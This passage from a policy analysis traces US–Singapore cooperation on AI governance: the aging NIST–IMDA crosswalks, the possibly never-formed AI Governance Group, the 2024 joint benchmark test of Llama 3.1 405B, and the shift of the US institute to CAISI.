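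These accounts can both be true. NIST also lists Japan's AI safety institute as the sole provider of two documents titled "J-AISI/NIST Crosswalk", so listing another agency as sole provider doesn't rule out a contribution from NIST. Most likely, IMDA wrote the 2025 table and NIST staff commented on it, but neither agency has published who did what. At a minimum, NIST staff checked the table against the page's conditions, including that a crosswalk accurately reflect the AI RMF. That review doesn't establish that the Singaporean checks were well chosen, and the table's slips are in those choices.

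Teo said the mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries", although neither framework is compulsory.

### How the tables have aged

A crosswalk consists almost entirely of reference numbers, so it becomes inaccurate when either side renumbers its framework. Singapore renumbered AI Verify in May 2025, and the 2023 table no longer matches the current edition. In the first row alone, NIST cites Reproducibility 3.14.1, Human Agency and Oversight 10.1.2 and Organisational Considerations 12.1, none of which exists in the new edition.

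Numbers that still exist but now mean something else are more dangerous. Accountability 9.1.1 used to cover internal structures and lines of communication; that check is now 9.5.1, and 9.1.1 covers the organisation's AI policy. The lender that bought a credit-scoring model would run into this problem repeatedly. Of the four entries for Manage 3 in the 2023 crosswalk, only Data Governance 8.1–8.3 still leads to the right place:

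| 2023 entry for Manage 3 | Where the content is now | What the old number means now |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 (data protection policy and privacy notice) | 1.3 and 1.4 | Telling people about the AI system |
| Reproducibility 3.13 (testing the vendor's accuracy claim) | 3.12 | Nothing |
| Accountability 9.5 (need for and knowledge of outside models) | 9.9 | Internal roles and incident management |

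The new edition would serve the lender better in other respects. Check 4.5.2 covers continuous monitoring of third-party systems and a fallback plan, which the lender's file lacked. But the 2025 crosswalk covers the Profile, which is for generative AI, and the lender's model isn't generative. For traditional AI, the old crosswalk is still the only one NIST lists between these two frameworks, and it works only with the June 2023 checklist. NIST has labelled an outdated crosswalk to an international standard as superseded, but as of June 2026 it had not done so for this one.

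The 2025 table may have the same problem. The AI Verify Foundation's page about the framework, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, gives different totals from the PDF edition. It lists four checks under data governance, for example, while the PDF has six and the crosswalk cites all six. The foundation doesn't explain the difference, so companies using the crosswalk should work from the PDF.

The numbers on the American side have not changed so far. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST (2026) included the task in a presentation in March 2026, and that August its web page for *AI RMF 1.0* still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress".

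The revision could affect both crosswalks. The 2023 crosswalk has a row for Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity. The action codes in the 2025 crosswalk contain subcategory numbers, so they would become misleading if NIST deleted or renumbered subcategories without updating the Profile. At least three of the Profile's actions name misinformation, and all four under Measure 2.12 concern environmental impact. If NIST also dropped those actions, Singapore would be left with checks that correspond to deleted American guidance.

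Neither table covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own) in detail. The term "autonomous agents" appears once in the Profile's 212 actions, in a list of security threats. Singapore has since issued separate guidance on agents, which Teo launched in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA announced an update on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

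It is unclear whether anyone has mapped this guidance to the American AI RMF. AlgeriaTech News reports that the guidance includes a crosswalk to the framework, but official sources do not appear to confirm this, and NIST's list of crosswalks did not include one in June 2026. The outlet also gives human accountability as one of the guidance's four themes, so a joint mapping for agents would need to cover human oversight. The 2025 table has only one citation on that topic.

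## The AI Governance Group and joint work on AI safety testing

Two agencies produced the crosswalks, which anyone can download. In October 2023 the two governments also said they wanted a standing group on AI governance, and in 2024 they made a series of promises about testing AI models for safety. These are much harder to trace, partly because few of them included a promise to publish anything.

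### Whether the AI Governance Group ever existed

In the Joint Vision Statement, the governments wrote that they "intend to launch" an AI Governance Group to advance shared principles and exchange information. They also wanted it to complement two sets of promises by AI companies. One was the US Voluntary AI Commitments, which leading developers had made to the White House from July 2023 and which included testing models before release. The other was "a potential multilateral AI Code of Conduct", probably the one the G7 published at the end of October 2023. The governments did not say which agencies would belong to the group or when it would first meet.

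Like the White House, MDDI blurred the difference between planning a group and having one. It used the heading "Establishment of a bilateral AI Governance Group" above a sentence saying only that the two countries "intend to launch" it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted US-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology (CET) Dialogue*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records the group's establishment as part of the launch and adds that NIST and IMDA would build it. The joint statement connects those two agencies only with the mapping, so the entry looks like a misreading rather than independent evidence.

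Better evidence dates from 5 June 2024, when Raimondo and Teo held a round table on AI with companies. Their ministries agreed on a fact sheet for the occasion, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information published as *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It refers to "the AI Governance Group established under the U.S.-Singapore CET Dialogue", and the U.S. Department of Commerce released the same wording. By then officials on both sides should have known whether the group existed. But the phrase appears in a list of other channels that the ministries' work was meant to complement, and the ministries gave no details of the group.

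Eight weeks later, the Dialogue's co-chairs reviewed their cooperation at the second session and did not mention the group in their fact sheet. Both governments have said only once that the group was established, and a web search finds no list of members, terms of reference or record of a meeting. A plausible explanation is that the group had become unnecessary, since in the June fact sheet the ministries gave NIST and IMDA the job of exchanging information on governance frameworks, which was much of the group's purpose.

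### The two safety institutes

By mid-2024 each country had an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and tests the safety of advanced AI. The American institute was part of NIST. In Singapore, IMDA gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

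A S$50 million grant from IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation had funded the centre since October 2022, covering "trust technologies" in general. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, IMDA is the institute's overall government agency. It sets baseline policy, deals with foreign institutes and shares the technical work with the centre.

This arrangement makes the July 2024 fact sheet confusing. The co-chairs listed cooperation between NIST and IMDA on testing separately from cooperation between the two safety institutes. But the American institute was part of NIST, and IMDA represented the Singaporean one abroad, so the same work could easily count under both items.

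### What became of the July 2024 promises

The most specific promise was that scientists from the two institutes would meet in September 2024 to "identify concrete projects" on testing and evaluation and on developing models securely. A search found no public account of the meeting, but it may well have taken place, because experts from both institutes were working on a joint test by October.

The co-chairs also promised to support the first gathering of an international network of AI safety institutes. According to NIST, the United States co-hosted the gathering in San Francisco in November 2024 and became the network's first chair, and Singapore was one of the ten initial members. Singapore's institute helped lead the joint test that members discussed at the gathering.

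NIST and IMDA agreed only to explore whether they could align their red-teaming guidelines and benchmarks, which they could do in a few meetings. The joint test is somewhat relevant to benchmarks, but it is unclear whether the agencies ever compared their red-teaming guidelines.

Singapore has gained experience of red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that IMDA ran in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to look for harms that depend on language and culture in the Asia-Pacific. The results supplied data for new benchmarks. In a second challenge, in 2026, participants from 14 countries tested whether AI applications leak data. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary on the page for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research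 Priorities*. IMDA could have used this experience in discussions with NIST, but the exercises are not evidence that it did.

The co-chairs named the International Organization for Standardization as a venue for work on international standards, but did not name an agency, draft or deadline. Both countries take part in that organisation regardless of the Dialogue, so even if their delegates supported the same text, it would be hard to show that the Dialogue was the reason.

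The commitment to joint research weakened between the two sessions. In 2023 the White House listed "joint research and educational funding opportunities" for the NSF and AI Singapore. By July 2024 the two bodies were "exploring" collaboration through grant calls on responsible AI. The NSF also planned to fund a workshop in Singapore on research with partners in South and Southeast Asia.

The two countries planned to train Southeast Asian officials through the US–Singapore Third Country Training Program, their existing scheme for jointly training officials from other countries. The co-chairs gave no start date or number of places. On 5 June, Commerce and IMDA had also said they would "seek to launch" an AI Talent Bridge, aimed especially at women, young people and future leaders in technology, but the July fact sheet does not include it. The governments' own texts describe only plans, and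 it is unclear whether the grant calls, the workshop or the training went ahead.

### The pilot test of 2024

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, and compared their results. Their technical experts met every week. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the design and findings.

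The institutes used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the given text, so it can show whether a model invents answers. MMMLU compares performance across 14 languages. The institutes acknowledged that models probably already scored close to the maximum on the first two. This didn't matter much, because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, not to find out whether Llama was safe.

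| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that their software set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. After they fixed these differences, the gap was 0.2 points.

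For SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, and the American team spent extra time improving its own. The American team's F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes, was 9.4 points above the British one. The test can't show which change helped more, because the Americans added detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning at the same time.

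The network reported only an American run of MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had written its examples of reasoning in English even when testing other languages, which may have contributed to the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

These findings bear directly on the promise to align benchmarks. Even if NIST and IMDA use the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable unless they also agree on prompts, length limits and scoring. The institutes also ran the model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, to discuss how to make such tools work together. The result is modest for safety but useful for comparing tests across countries.

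The Dialogue most likely gave ministers' backing to work the agencies already meant to do. It may deserve some credit for the test, since its co-chairs had called in July 2024 for joint projects on testing and for support for the San Francisco meeting, and the test was a joint project that supported the meeting. But the institutes do not mention the Dialogue in their account of the test, and their plans were older. The two ministries had already written in the June fact sheet that the institutes were "planning important collaborations". IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* page describes discussions about joint research with both the British and American institutes. The UK then co-led the test, which was for the network.

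### What changed when the US institute became CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and kept testing AI models, but Lutnick changed its priorities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre's main tasks are to

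- act as the AI industry's main contact in government for testing, through voluntary agreements with developers
- evaluate "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- assess the AI systems of adversaries, including possible backdoors
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"
- help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards"

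Some of Lutnick's list is compatible with working with Singapore, which also wants better evaluation methods and whose frameworks are voluntary. The last task fits less well with the 2024 promise to cooperate on international standards. Singapore's institute also works on subjects absent from the list. It concentrates on AI agents and on testing across languages and cultures, and it studies social effects such as emotional dependence on AI.

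The two institutes have continued to meet in the network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. At that meeting, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

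The network's first full guidance followed at a meeting in Seoul later in 2026. It is for independent organisations that evaluate AI, and it builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. Its topics include model settings and scoring criteria, the kind of details that had made the institutes' scores differ in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute wrote an accompanying article on how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. So there is good evidence that the United States and Singapore, two of the network's ten members, still contribute to common methods.

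### Joint tests without the United States

The American role in the network's joint tests had begun to shrink before CAISI existed. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which published its results in February 2025. Members translated prompts into ten languages and had people check the automated graders' verdicts, which were less reliable in some languages, such as Telugu and Farsi. The United States contributed "input and analysis" to a separate part on cybersecurity, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The longer report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), does not name the United States among the participants.

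The third exercise was on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for which it ran tests in nine languages, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists institutes and government offices from Singapore, the UK, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. The United States is the only network member missing from the list. The report gives no reason, and CAISI may have had other priorities.

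Singapore's AI Safety Institute has also worked with single partners. It worked with South Korea's institute to test whether agents could complete 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks without leaking data, and they found that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle the data. It also translated safety benchmarks with Japan's institute and studied automated graders with Canada's. Its page describing these projects lists none with CAISI alone. CAISI and the Singapore institute may still exchange results privately, especially on security, but bilateral testing of the kind ministers described in July 2024 is not publicly visible.

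Singapore has meanwhile made agreements with American companies. On 12 June 2026, it signed one with Microsoft to explore ways to test the most advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, Anthropic agreed to a memorandum with MDDI to hold technical exchanges with the government and evaluate Anthropic's models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). CAISI's mandate also provides for voluntary agreements with developers, so each government can now work with the companies independently of the other.
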